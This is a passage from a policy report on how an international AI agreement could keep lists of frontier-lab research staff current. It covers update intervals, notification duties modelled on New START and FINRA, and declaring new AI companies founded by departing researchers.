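A short deadline also prevents people from excusing omissions as ordinary delay. If notifications are due within 10 days, leaving someone who joined eight months ago off the list is a breach.

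Even daily reports would be of limited use if they named only the employer, because thirty extra departures in a month might not stand out at a large lab. On a 40-person project with an annual departure rate of 0.20, however, we would expect only 0.67 departures a month. If people left independently, five or more would leave in the same month by chance about once in 1,600 months. The list must therefore show who works on which project.

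### When people leave together

However, one person's resignation can make close colleagues more likely to resign, so their departure rate is not constant. In June 2026 John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's work on AlphaFold, left for Anthropic, and Nolan reports that two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed.

When people leave in groups, the expected number of stale entries stays the same as long as the average departure rate does, but the actual number varies much more. In a lab of 1,000 people with a departure rate of 0.20, about 16 people leave in an average 30-day period. If they leave independently, the number will usually be between 8 and 24, and a month with thirty or more departures happens about once in fifty years. If they always leave in groups of ten, nobody leaves in 19 per cent of months and at least thirty people leave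 in 23 per cent. The formula gives the same average in both cases, but in the second it is a poor estimate for almost every month.

This also weakens the alarm for the 40-person project. Five people may leave in a month because they are founding a company together, which is quite common and usually innocent, so inspectors who ask about clusters of departures should expect many ordinary explanations. An interval based only on the average departure rate would also be too long when updates matter most, because a group departure can make a list badly wrong the day after an update.

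Hiring is uneven too. A lab may hire a class of graduates in September, or acquire a start-up and gain all its staff at once. *On Sample-Path Staleness in Lazy Data Replication* (Li, Cline and Loguinov) models copies of data whose originals change at times that don't follow a Poisson process. Nobody has fitted such a model to AI staff. Doing so would require the dates of individual job changes and a record of who worked together.

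If complete lists are due on known dates, a government can also move a team to secret work the day after one list and bring the team back before the next, so that every list is correct on its date. Unpredictable dates would prevent this but make the list less accurate for the same number of updates, because some of the gaps between updates would be long. By Cho and Garcia-Molina's formula for random updates, average omissions in the base case would rise from 5 to 9 per cent if the dates were completely random and 90 days apart on average. Keeping the regular dates and adding one or two surprise requests a year would avoid that loss of accuracy. Notifications also help, because the government would have to report the team's departure or break the rule.

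### How electoral registers decay

No personnel declaration exists to test these calculations, but Britain has measured how quickly a much larger list of people, its electoral registers, goes out of date. The Electoral Commission's *The completeness and accuracy of electoral registers in Great Britain* (2010) describes a system in which local officials contacted every household each autumn and published a new register on 1 December. People who moved during the year could report their new address, and officials published those changes monthly from January to September. Britain therefore combined a yearly update with notifications, although in practice it left the notifications to voters.

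The Electoral Commission, the United Kingdom's independent elections body, measures the completeness and accuracy of the electoral register. Completeness is the share of eligible people who are registered. Accuracy falls when the register contains false entries, mostly for people who have moved away. The Commission estimated that completeness drops by around 10 percentage points in the 12 months after a new register comes out, mainly because people move house.

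*New report shows at least 6m people not registered to vote* (Electoral Commission, 2011) reports on the Commission's later national survey. It puts the registers at 85 to 87 per cent complete in December 2010 and 82.3 per cent complete in April 2011. If completeness started at 86 per cent and decayed at a constant rate, that rate would have to be about 0.13 a year to produce the four-month fall. Over a full year, completeness would fall by 10 to 11 points, which is close to the earlier estimate. This agreement is only weak support for the formula, because the April figure comes from a survey of households while the December figure is an estimate. Starting points between 85 and 87 per cent give yearly falls of 8 to 13 points.

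The notifications did little to slow the decay. In the eight areas the Electoral Commission studied for its 2010 report, only about a tenth to a quarter of people who moved used the option to update their registration during the year. In seven of these areas, 92 per cent of eligible people who had lived at an address for at least five years were registered there, compared with 21 per cent of those who had arrived within the past year. The Commission found in 2011 that only 14 per cent of people who had moved since the autumn had registered at their new address by April.

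AI employers should do much better than that. A voter who moves house has little reason to think about the register until an election, but an employer has to put a new recruit on the payroll within weeks, could report hundreds of people through one office, and would face penalties for failing to report. The British figures are more useful as a warning against relying on people to report their own moves than as a forecast of how many AI staff would go unreported.

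They also show that a list can be poor on the day of an update. About one eligible person in seven was missing from the December 2010 registers, before much decay had occurred. The formulas above assume no errors at the start. If a personnel list omits 5 per cent of staff even when new, omissions in the base case reach 14 per cent after 90 days instead of 10, and more frequent copies of the same faulty list will never bring them below 5 per cent. The Electoral Reform Society's *Briefing on Modernising Electoral Registration* (2026) reports that completeness in Great Britain stayed between 82 and 86 per cent from 2011 to 2023. (The society campaigns for changes to the voting system.)

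Copying from an old register can carry its errors into the new one. British officials could carry forward the names of people who had not replied, and the Electoral Commission found that they did this more than twice as often as a decade earlier. The practice kept eligible voters on the register but probably also kept many who had moved. When Northern Ireland stopped carrying names forward and built its registers from scratch, its registration rate dropped from 95 to 86 per cent. An employer preparing a complete personnel list should also start from scratch, using its current payroll and project records, because mistakes may survive for years if it only edits the previous list.

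### Complete lists, notifications or both

Notifications give the most current list if employers send them, and they involve less data. At the base-case rates, a party with 5,000 covered staff would have about 3,400 hires and departures a year, or 65 a week. Complete lists every 90 days would contain about 22,000 entries over the year, and monthly lists about 67,000. However, a computer can export these entries with little effort, so most of the work is probably confirming who is on a covered project. Employers have to do that for each new hire under either rule.

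With notifications, it is unclear whether an employer that reports no hires in March made none or forgot to report them. A forgotten hire stays off the list until that person leaves, so the errors accumulate. Complete lists correct these mistakes at each update. The table shows the peak level of omissions in the base case, assuming that employers report some hires on day 10 and forget the rest until the next complete list.

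| Share of hires reported on time | Notifications only, after three years | Notifications and a yearly list | Notifications and a 90-day list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 90% | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| 75% | 19% | 9% | 3% |
| 25% | 53% | 26% | 7% |

The bottom row corresponds to the best of the British areas. Even there, voluntary notifications add little to a yearly list, reducing omissions from 34 per cent to 26.

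Complete lists are also easier to audit because each one covers a single date. Inspectors can compare it with that day's payroll, and a named official can sign it. Scher suggests a similar periodic statement, in which at least five employees from different divisions attest that their organisation is doing no prohibited research. The precedent is the American Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial reports every quarter. Scher warns that a highly competent violator could defeat such attestations, and the same is true of a signed list.

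With both kinds of report, the authority can check one against the other. It takes the last complete list, adds the reported hires, removes the reported departures and compares the result with the new list, name by name. Each mismatch is a change that someone failed to report or reported wrongly. The check catches ordinary carelessness with little effort and shows which employers are careless, but it will not catch anyone the party has deliberately left out of both reports. The chip rules in the draft by Scher and colleagues already combine a 90-day register with advance notice of transfers, so doing the same for people would not require a new kind of institution.

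The strongest alternative is a complete list every 30 days with no notifications. It is simple, it fits the monthly payroll that many employers already run, and its omissions peak at 3.3 per cent in the base case. Notifications with a 90-day list do better only if employers report at least 74 per cent of hires on time. At the faster hiring rate of 0.82, the threshold is 73 per cent, so the choice depends much more on how reliably employers report than on how fast they hire.

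Nobody knows what share of changes employers would report on time. An agreement could require both monthly lists and 10-day notifications in its first year, when departures would probably be highest anyway. The authority could then compare the two to measure the share each employer reported on time. Employers well above the threshold could move to 90-day lists, while the others kept sending complete lists every month.

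## Notifying hires, departures and changes of role

A notification duty works only if employers know which changes to report. A rule that covers only people joining or leaving the company would miss those who start or stop working on a covered project without changing employer.

Nolan cites a *Financial Times* report from July 2026 that DeepMind had reassigned most of the AlphaFold2 paper's authors over the preceding year. Some went to projects related to Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. Others went to enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion or Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that Google's parent also owns. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues leaves research on specific applications, including drug discovery, unrestricted as long as it does not advance general capabilities. Under those terms, a researcher who moved from AlphaFold to Gemini could become a covered person,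 but a list that recorded only employers would not show the change.

Access to the project is a better trigger for notification than when someone "began contributing", which inspectors would find much harder to establish. Computer systems log the dates when an employer opens and closes a person's account on the project's code or computing cluster, so inspectors can check them. But an access test includes IT staff who never touch the research, and it misses a senior scientist who only gives advice. An agreement could exempt some support jobs by title and count anyone who directs a covered project, with or without an account.

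None of the draft agreements lists the events that an employer would have to report. A workable list might look like this:

| Event | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a covered project, as a recruit or from another team | Before access begins |
| Someone loses access but remains an employee | 10 days |
| Someone's employment or contract ends | 10 days |
| Someone moves between covered projects or takes charge of one | 10 days |
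| A secondment or absence of more than 30 days begins or ends | 10 days |
| The employer discovers an error in an earlier report | 10 days from discovery |

Pay rises and ordinary promotions are absent because they don't affect whom inspectors would interview or where they would find them.

The deadline for reporting new access is the strictest because anyone whose arrival goes unreported is missing from the list. It is also the easiest to meet, since the employer decides when to open the account. Employers have less control over departures, which can happen without warning.

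### Who reports, and in what form

The employer should report hires, departures and changes of role, because it knows who works on which project and a government usually doesn't. The duty that Scher would place on individuals makes sense for researchers who work alone, but British electoral registers show that people often fail to report their own moves.

A treaty binds states, however, so the employer would probably report to a national agency, which would pass the report on to the verification authority. The report should reach the authority within the 10 days. If the employer and the agency each had 10 days, the delay could double.

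The person named in a notice should get a copy. When a broker leaves a firm in the United States, the firm must file a Form U5 with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms, and give the broker a copy. A copy would let researchers correct a wrong date, and those who start on a covered project but never receive one would have reason to suspect that their employer has left them off the list.

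Negotiators could model the notification form on one from New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The US Department of Defense has published the treaty's notification forms, including Format 30, which amends the list of inspectors and aircrew whom each side might send. It gives each person's full name, date and place of birth, and passport number. Additions and deletions have separate sections, and a correction shows the previous data beside the new data. A version for AI staff would also need the employer, project, role and effective date. It should use a permanent identifier, because many countries issue a new passport number at each renewal.

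Three other features of the forms would be useful:

- Each side numbers its notifications in order within the year, so the recipient can tell if one has gone missing.
- A notification cites any earlier one about the same matter. A departure report could cite the report of the person's arrival.
- A report of a change in numbers also gives the new total. If a lab reports one departure and a new total of 412, but the authority counts 413, one of them has made a mistake.

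Like the comparison of notifications with complete lists, these checks catch carelessness but not deliberate omissions.

When a New START notification was unclear, the recipient could send a formal query, and the other side had to clarify. Scher and colleagues set deadlines for queries in which one state suspects another of a violation. The accused state must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and explain within 5 days, half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Queries about minor errors in a personnel notification, such as a misspelt surname, can have longer deadlines.

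Corrections should leave the original report readable and show when the employer made the change. Otherwise an employer that forgot to report someone in March could "correct" the March report in August and appear to have been on time. A correction that adds a person should therefore count as a late notification. The penalty should be lighter if the employer found the mistake before the inspectors did, because a heavy penalty would encourage employers to hide mistakes.

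Employers should also send a short statement in any month without changes. The Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) more information about a country's nuclear activities, has a similar rule for its yearly updates. Under this monthly requirement, an employer that sends nothing is in breach, and one that forgets a hire and reports no changes has made a false statement, although the report alone doesn't prove that nothing changed.

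### Double reporting

When someone moves between two employers with covered projects, the old employer should report a departure and the new one an arrival. The authority matches the two reports by the person's identifier. If it receives only the departure, the new employer may have failed to report. If it receives only the arrival, the old employer's list is probably out of date.

FINRA already uses a system of this kind. When a broker changes firms, the old firm files a Form U5, and the new firm files a Form U4 to register the broker. The broker can't do business that requires registration until FINRA approves the registration, so the new firm has a strong incentive to file. Requiring a report before an AI researcher gains access would create a similar incentive.

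If every employer reported 90 per cent of changes on time and their mistakes were independent, the old and new employers would both fail to report a move on time in only 1 per cent of cases. The failures might not be independent, however, because a government that wanted to hide someone could tell both employers to say nothing.

Having both the old and new employers report a move is much less useful when a recruit comes from outside frontier AI, because the old employer has nothing to report. Such recruits make up 71 per cent of hires in the base case used to compare update intervals. If listed employers report 90 per cent of departures, their reports would therefore reveal only about a quarter of the hires that new employers forget to report.

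Most unmatched reports will therefore have an innocent explanation. To help the authority spot the suspicious ones, an arrival report should name the person's last covered post, if any, and a departure report should name the next employer, if known. The authority could then query an arrival from DeepMind if DeepMind had reported no departure, and ignore an arrival from a bank. Some leavers will refuse to say where they are going, and the authority would have to follow them up separately.

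### Deadlines in existing regimes

Existing reporting deadlines range from five days to more than a year. The last column of the table shows the share of current AI staff who would be missing from a list if employers hired at the base-case rate and reported hires just within each deadline.

| Regime | What it covers | Deadline | Staff missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START | Each change in the data on missiles, launchers and bombers | 5 days | 0.6% |
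| US arms exporters | Material changes to a company's registration | 5 days | 0.6% |
| UK visa sponsors | A sponsored worker's resignation, dismissal or change of job | 10 working days | 1.6% |
| FINRA Form U5 | A broker's departure | 30 days | 3.3% |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | The past year's activities at declared chemical plants | 90 days after the year ends | Up to 40% |
| IAEA Additional Protocol | The past year's changes to nuclear-related sites and activities | 15 May | Up to 43% |

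The yearly deadlines suit chemical plants and nuclear sites, which rarely move, but they would be too slow for AI staff. A change on 1 January need not reach the IAEA until 15 May of the following year, more than 16 months later. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a faster rule for changes of plan. If a plant adds an activity that its government has not declared for the year, the government must report it at least five days before it begins.

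The two regimes for individual workers allow between two weeks and a month, so 10 days would be demanding but not extraordinary. Employers sometimes miss even these longer deadlines, and FINRA has fined firms for filing late. In Britain the Home Office can revoke an employer's licence to sponsor workers, but it does so for many kinds of breach, so the number of revocations doesn't show how often employers report late. Some governments also miss the yearly deadlines for chemical declarations.

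The five-day rule for arms exporters comes from the DDTC, the State Department office that registers them. Under its 2013 guidance, the five days run from the date a change takes effect. This is sensible, because a deadline that ran from the day head office heard of a change would reward employers for keeping poor records.

Under New START, each side had to send a complete update within 30 days of the end of every six-month period, in addition to the five-day notifications. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2024) reports that Russia blocked inspections in August 2022 and postponed a meeting of the treaty's consultative commission that November. But Russia kept sending notifications until 28 February 2023, the day it told the United States that it was suspending the treaty. Perhaps notifications lasted longer because they are less intrusive than inspections.

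The United States called the suspension legally invalid, but it could not make Russia resume. It withheld its own data update that March and its notifications from 1 June. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the State Department had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads in 2024. However, it thought Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number for part of the year, and it could not certify compliance. Notifications had helped track small changes, for example when a missile went into storage and its warheads no longer counted as deployed.

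This is a bad sign for personnel declarations, because the violation inspectors most want to notice is also small, perhaps thirty people out of thousands. If one party stopped reporting, its list would quickly go out of date, and the other party would probably stop too, as the United States did.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Such a deal does not replace the treaty's dated reports on individual missiles.

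### Contractors, joint posts, secondments and leave

A supplier pays contractors, but the company running the covered project gives them access. That company should report them, since the supplier may know only that it sent twenty engineers to a customer. The entry should name both companies. Remote work can involve several countries. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country whose employee lives in a second and operates chips in a third. Their draft makes each state responsible for activities on its own territory. For notifications, it would be simpler to give the main duty to the state where the company runs the project and require that state to name the other two.

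Second jobs are common among academic AI researchers, so the list must allow a professor who also works at a lab to have two current posts under one identifier. If the professor leaves the lab, the lab reports the end of that post, and the university reports nothing unless it has a covered project of its own. There should be no minimum number of hours for a post to be declared, because otherwise a government could staff a project with people who each worked on it one day a week, without declaring them.

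New START's rules for heavy bombers are a good model for secondments. When a bomber visited another location for more than 24 hours, its owner had to report the visit, the location and the bomber's home base, then send another notification when the visit ended. An employer could do the same when it lends someone to another organisation for more than 30 days. The person would stay on the home employer's list, with the host's name and an expected return date. If the host had a covered project, it would also report the person's access.

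Long leave is harder to handle because reporting a six-month absence could reveal a pregnancy or an illness to a foreign government. But unreported leave would be an easy cover for secret work, since the person would stay on the payroll and nobody would expect to see them at the office. A reasonable compromise is for employers to report the absence and the expected return date, but not the reason. Inspectors could still ask for an interview, though they should accept a delay when someone is ill or has just had a child.

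### A resignation with six months' notice

An employer that keeps leavers idle on full pay, as DeepMind reportedly does, lets their knowledge go out of date before they reach a competitor. The law on such restrictions varies widely. California does not enforce most non-compete clauses, so a researcher there can resign and join a rival within days. Chinese law allows restrictions of up to two years after the job ends, if the employer pays compensation.

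Consider an invented researcher, Ines Novak, who works on a covered project at Lab A in London and has a six-month notice period.

| Date | What happens | Report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Novak resigns but continues to work | None |
| 5 March | Lab A closes her access and sends her home | Lab A reports by 15 March that her access has ended and her contract runs until 1 September |
| 1 September | Her contract ends | Lab A reports her departure by 11 September, citing its March report |
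| 6 September | She starts on a covered project at Lab B | Lab B reports her arrival before it opens her account, using the same identifier and naming Lab A |

If Lab A reported only the end of her contract, the list would show her on its project for 180 days after she stopped working on it. If it reported only the loss of access and the authority then removed her name, she would disappear from the list for 185 days, like someone who had joined a secret project. With both reports, the authority can record that she is still an employee but has no project.

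Lab B's report may arrive before Lab A's second one, because Lab A has until 11 September. The matching software should therefore wait until both deadlines have passed before raising a query. If Lab B has not reported by then and Novak has not said where she is going, the authority could ask Lab A on 12 September, then contact her directly. She might have joined a university or be taking a year off.

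The notice period is a risk, since a government could ask a skilled researcher who is at home on full pay to help with secret work. Inspectors should therefore be able to interview people on notice. This may be easier than interviewing former staff, because Lab A still employs Novak and can ask her to attend.

Under a Chinese-style restriction, her employment would end before the waiting period began, so Lab A would send one departure report, including the date she could join a competitor. Any duties of her own as a former employee would be separate.

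### When a company hires another company's team

Large technology companies have sometimes hired most of a start-up's key staff and licensed its technology without buying the company. Microsoft did this with Inflection AI in March 2024, reportedly for about $650 million. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI that August and rehired Noam Shazeer, one of Google's former researchers. Nolan reports that Shazeer left Google again in June 2026 to join OpenAI.

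A rule based on ownership would miss licence-and-hire deals, in which a start-up can keep its name and owners while its researchers move to another company. The DDTC, for example, has an ownership rule that requires arms exporters to give 60 days' notice before a sale or transfer to a foreign person. In September 2024, Britain's competition authority looked beyond the legal form and decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger it could review.

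If a start-up and another company both had covered projects, individual notifications would record each researcher's move between them, but not what happened to the start-up's project, models and chips. An agreement could therefore require the two companies to file a joint report when many people move between them, listing their names and identifying who now controls the start-up's project.

A better trigger for this report than a fixed number of people would be one company hiring a quarter of a single project's team within 90 days. Ordinary turnover at a large lab could reach a fixed number without any deal. For example, a lab that loses 20% of its 2,000 researchers each year loses about 400 people, and if a quarter of them join Anthropic, as at DeepMind, that is about 25 people every 90 days. The team-based trigger would also cover a company that hired the team gradually, without signing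 a licence. Teams that leave to found their own company need a different rule, because at first there is no new employer to file the second report.

### How many notifications to expect

Zeki's count of 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies gives a rough idea of the volume. Multiplying it by the base-case departure and hiring rates gives

20,900 × (0.20 + 0.41) ≈ 12,700 notifications a year

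or 35 a day. This assumes a constant headcount. If it grew by 23 per cent over the year, as the base case implies, the total would be about 14,200. Managers, whom Zeki leaves out, would add to the total, but some of the people it counts might not work on covered projects.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* counts 19,852 New START notifications since February 2011. If that count dates from spring 2020, as the title suggests, the two countries together exchanged about 2,200 a year, or six a day. The State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* had already counted over 2,300 by 2012, so the pace seems to have been fairly steady. AI personnel would generate about 12,700 notifications a year, roughly six times as many. New START's numbering system allows each country 9,999 a year, so a single country that sent all 12,700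 would run out of numbers in mid-October.

A computer could easily handle the volume, and most reports would need no human attention. About 5,000 of the 12,700 reports would be matching pairs for the 2,500 people who moved between listed employers. Another 6,100 would be arrivals from elsewhere. The remaining 1,700, fewer than five a day, would be departures to somewhere off the list. These would need the most follow-up. At two hours each, they would take about 3,400 hours a year, which is the work of roughly two full-time staff.

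Changes of project would add an unknown number of notifications, since nobody publishes a rate for them. If covered staff changed project every two years on average, that would add 10,450 a year and bring the total to 64 a day. Notice periods would add as many as 4,200 more if every leaver had one.

The first months of an agreement would probably be much busier. If covered staff fell by 90 per cent over the first year, about 3,600 people would leave covered projects in the first 30 days. The authority would receive about 120 departure reports a day while it was still recruiting its own staff.

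## Declaring new companies founded by former staff

When a researcher leaves to found a company, the company may at first have nobody to report the researcher's arrival. It may have no office, product or public name, and its founders are busy recruiting and raising money. In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) writes that his new company, Discovery Loop, held more than 400 job interviews, mostly in a café, before it had an office.

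Discovery Loop now has 43 people, so if one form is forgotten, the list could be missing a team as large as the secret one inspectors worry about. A government could also claim that thirty missing researchers had left to found a start-up, and inspectors would find that hard to disprove until start-ups have to declare themselves.

### How many companies lab staff found

Journalists call new companies that aim to do frontier AI research "neolabs". News organisations have named many of them but don't seem to have published a count. Hornstein, Gardizy and Muppidi, reporters at The Information, write that many researchers have left OpenAI, Google and Meta to found neolabs, but relatively few have left Anthropic. This fits the low departure rate that Zeki's data imply for Anthropic.

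The available counts of these companies are only leads. Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm, counts more than 40 neolabs that raised $40 billion over about three years. More than 40 founders came from DeepMind, more than from the other three frontier labs combined. Radical co-led Discovery Loop's funding round, so it has an interest in making the field look active. Keenable's *51 startups by frontier-lab alumni have raised $10M+* (2026), a machine-generated census, lists 51 companies up to 3 September 2026.

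Neither source gives a rate for 2025 and 2026. Radical's figure includes founders who came straight from universities, while Keenable's list may include older companies. If Radical's 40 companies appeared over two to three years, that is 13 to 20 a year. The true number must be higher, because neither count can include companies that are still secret. But even if it were ten times as high, the authority would receive at most about 200 founding notices a year, or four a week. It could easily read them all, though finding out about founders who don't file would be much harder.

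### Three companies, from departure to disclosure

Ineffable Intelligence is a London company that aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and error). Geordie Rose, a Canadian entrepreneur, set it up in November 2025 for his friend David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind and was apparently on sabbatical. CorpSignals' *Ineffable Intelligence Ltd*, a copy of UK register data, gives the date as 19 November. It also gives the business category "professional services" and an address that 1,399 companies share. An official would have found nothing in that entry to connect the company with DeepMind.

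Silver became a director of his new company on 16 January 2026, after leaving DeepMind. Two weeks later, Kahn (2026) reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* that the company was already recruiting researchers and looking for money. Silver's web page still listed him as leader of the DeepMind team.

Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April. On 16 June, Adshead (2026) reported its contract for Nvidia chips in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*. In September, Kahn (2026) reported six senior hires, four of them from DeepMind, in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*. Constantin (2026) points out in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* that the appointments would have stayed invisible if the hires had not updated their LinkedIn profiles.

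Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals announced their company, Discovery Loop, on 5 August 2026, while they were still leaving Google. They named its main investors, including Google's parent, Alphabet. They would not give the amount invested, according to Kumar (2026) in *Four top Google AI researchers form new startup*. By 2 December they had closed a $1.2 billion funding round. Dean writes that within several days of the launch the team had built its own file system and software to schedule work on a computing cluster.

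The company grew from four people to 43 in 119 days. If it grew by a constant percentage and nobody left, its hiring rate was

ln(43/4) ÷ (119/365) ≈ 7.3 a year

which is about 18 times the base-case rate of 0.41. A list from launch day would have omitted 83 per cent of the staff after 90 days, and keeping omissions below 10 per cent would have taken a new list every five days. Periodic updates are therefore nearly useless for a company this young. It has to report each person before their access begins, as established employers would.

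Thinking Machines Lab shows how quickly a founding team can break up. Mira Murati left as OpenAI's chief technology officer in September 2024 and unveiled the company in February 2025. It raised $2 billion in July 2025 and released its first product in October, according to *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026). Late that year one co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, left for Meta. In January 2026 two more, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI with another member of the founding team. Axios reported that Lilian Weng left the following summer, making her the fourth co-founder to leave within a year.

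Zoph reportedly told Murati on a Monday that he was considering leaving, and he was out by Wednesday. A start-up that relies on one founder to file its reports could lose that person just as suddenly, so the form should name a second contact.

The table shows when each company would have become declarable under different rules, as far as public information allows.

| Trigger | Ineffable Intelligence | Discovery Loop | Thinking Machines Lab |
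|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | 19 November 2025 | August 2026 or earlier | Unknown |
| First person from a covered post | 16 January 2026 | August 2026 | By February 2025 |
| Funding round | April 2026 | Between August and 2 December 2026 | July 2025 |
| Computing contract | By 16 June 2026 | Unknown, probably August 2026 | Unknown |
| Start of covered work | Unknown | Probably August 2026 | Unknown |
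| *First public report, for comparison* | 30 January 2026 | 5 August 2026 | February 2025 |

The second row assumes that an agreement had already been in force and that the founders' old posts had been covered ones.

### Choosing the trigger

Incorporation comes first for Ineffable, but a rule that made every new company file a declaration would cover far too many companies. Jenkins-Smalley (2026), in *Britain's next generation of founders is starting earlier*, cites an analysis of 474,121 British companies incorporated in the year to July 2026, or about 1,300 a day. Even if all 51 companies on Keenable's list had been among them, they would have made up only about one in 9,300.

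A government could instead automatically compare the names of new directors with its personnel declaration. Founders wouldn't have to do anything, but the check would have missed Ineffable for 58 days, because Rose was its only director during that time. The register may also be wrong. Companies House's *OPEN DATA INSTITUTE persons with significant control* carries a notice that the registrar does not check the accuracy of filings. It also shows that one person who gained control of voting rights in April 2026 had until 19 November to verify their identity. Founders can also start work before they incorporate a company.

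The first covered hire is a better trigger. The duty would begin when someone who recently held a covered post starts working for a new AI company, as a founder or an employee, paid or unpaid. This trigger would burden only companies with such people. However, it would miss teams whose members have never worked at a lab, and Radical reports that some founders now form teams at universities and raise money without having worked in industry.

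A funding round involves outsiders and leaves records. American start-ups that use the most common exemption from securities registration already have to file a short notice, Form D, within 15 days of first selling shares. But a company can start work before it raises money. Thore Graepel left DeepMind in the summer of 2026 and unveiled his company, Metis Reasoning, on 19 October. It had a working prototype by then, although he was reportedly still raising a large round (Butcher, 2026, *AlphaGo co-creator comes out of stealth with startup to kill hallucinations*). A founder who is rich or secretly funded by a government may never hold a round.

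A computing contract best indicates what a company can do. Radical estimates that computing takes well over half of a typical neolab's spending, and only a few cloud providers would have to report. For Ineffable, this trigger would have come as late as June, five months after Silver became a director, though the company may have signed before the announcement or rented smaller amounts earlier. The trigger would also miss early work on algorithms that needs only a few chips.

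The start of covered work is closest to what an agreement would restrict, and it applies to university teams as well as people who have left labs. But only the people doing the work know when it started.

So no single trigger is enough, and a reasonable rule would require a founding notice within 10 days of the first covered hire, and in any case before the company starts covered work or rents more computing capacity than sixteen H100s, the threshold in the MIRI draft. Silver's notice would have been due on 26 January, four days before Fortune published its story. The authority would therefore learn little about famous founders that it couldn't soon read in the news. It would learn more from companies like Metis, which might have had to file weeks or months before anyone announced them, and most from founders whom no journalist follows.

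### Who should report

The founder should have the main duty to declare a new company, since nobody else knows as early who is joining and what they plan to do. But founders are also the most likely to be unaware of the rule, so their former employer could help by giving every leaver the founding form with their copy of the departure notice.

The former employer's departure report would name the new company, if known. In Silver's case, DeepMind would also have reported his long absence, which might have been the first sign of his plans. But departing staff often keep their plans from an employer that may soon be a competitor. The employer should have to report only what it already knows, because it could use a duty to investigate as an excuse to harass a rival.

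Investors learn about companies very early. A partner at Flying Fish, the firm that wrote Ineffable's first cheque, approached Silver in early 2024, about two years before he left DeepMind. If investors had to report such conversations, they would file many notices about companies that are never founded. Even serious talks can run for months. *Former OpenAI chief product officer seeks a valuation* (Sunil, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Kevin Weil was seeking money for a science start-up, which he launched as Warp Sciences in October. The duty to report should therefore begin when an investor signs, and it should apply only to the lead investor. Discovery Loop has more than 200 individual investors, and having each of them file the same name would be pointless.

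Some investors are states. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund, has announced a stake in Ineffable, so the government would have good information about the company but also a financial reason to protect it from awkward questions. Osawa and Yang report in *Former Alibaba Star Researcher Starts New AI Lab, Seeks $2 Billion Valuation* that Junyang Lin, who led research on the Qwen models, was in talks with two Chinese venture firms. If those firms reported to a Chinese agency, other parties would depend on that agency to pass the notice on.

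Cloud providers are the most useful check on founders who don't file. A provider knows which customers rent large numbers of AI chips, and it could send the authority the name of any customer that passed the threshold. The authority would then look for a matching founding notice. The provider wouldn't know who worked for the customer, and it couldn't report companies that bought their own chips. The MIRI draft's chip register would cover those companies if their clusters were large enough.

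These reports are less independent than they look, because several could fail together if Alphabet's lawyers misread the rule. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, describes Google as Ineffable's infrastructure partner, so one corporate group was both Silver's former employer and his cloud provider. Alphabet also formerly employed Discovery Loop's founders and is one of the company's investors.

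### A founder who moves into drug discovery

In July 2026 Miles Wang, a researcher on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team, was leaving to start a company that had no name or product. *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup* (Dina, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that he was in talks to raise about $200 million and that several other OpenAI researchers planned to follow him. The company might build AI models to find new uses for approved drugs and drugs that had failed in trials. Wang disputed the figures and the description of the company but offered no corrections.

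If the description is right, the company would probably not be a covered project, because the MIRI draft exempts most research on specific applications. OpenAI would report Wang's departure, but the new company's staff would not be listed.

But the authority couldn't safely rely on the label "drug discovery", because a large model for drug research may need the same hardware as a large general model. Several people from one lab would be moving together, and they'd know how to train general models. If they raised $200 million and spent half of it on chips at the 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s, they could buy 3,200 H100s, two hundred times the MIRI threshold.

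Other companies' descriptions are no more reliable as a guide. Discovery Loop also presents itself as a science and engineering company, yet Kumar reports that it is interested in recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more powerful AI. Dean writes that the company's agents have run more than 5,000 automated "improvement loops", some on its own models. This is much closer to what an agreement would restrict than a search for new uses of old drugs is. Warp Sciences, at the other extreme, plans an automated laboratory to do drug chemistry that American companies now outsource to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M*).

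Wang should therefore file a founding notice, but not a staff list. The notice would give his identifier and those of any colleagues from covered posts, describe the work in a sentence or two, and estimate how much computing the company would use. If the authority accepted that the work was exempt, he would need to write again only if the company passed the computing threshold or changed its field. Inspectors trying to trace a team that had left OpenAI would then know where to ask. Without the notice, a group leaving for an unnamed company would look the same as a group starting a secret project.

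### Would the duty deter founders or expose their plans?

Founders have good reasons for secrecy. A former employer might try to stop them, or a rival might copy the idea. A new lab's staff list would also be useful to recruiters. Thinking Machines lost much of its founding team to larger companies even without a leak of that kind. Having to declare a new company might deter some people from founding one, especially if a mistake on the form could bring a penalty.

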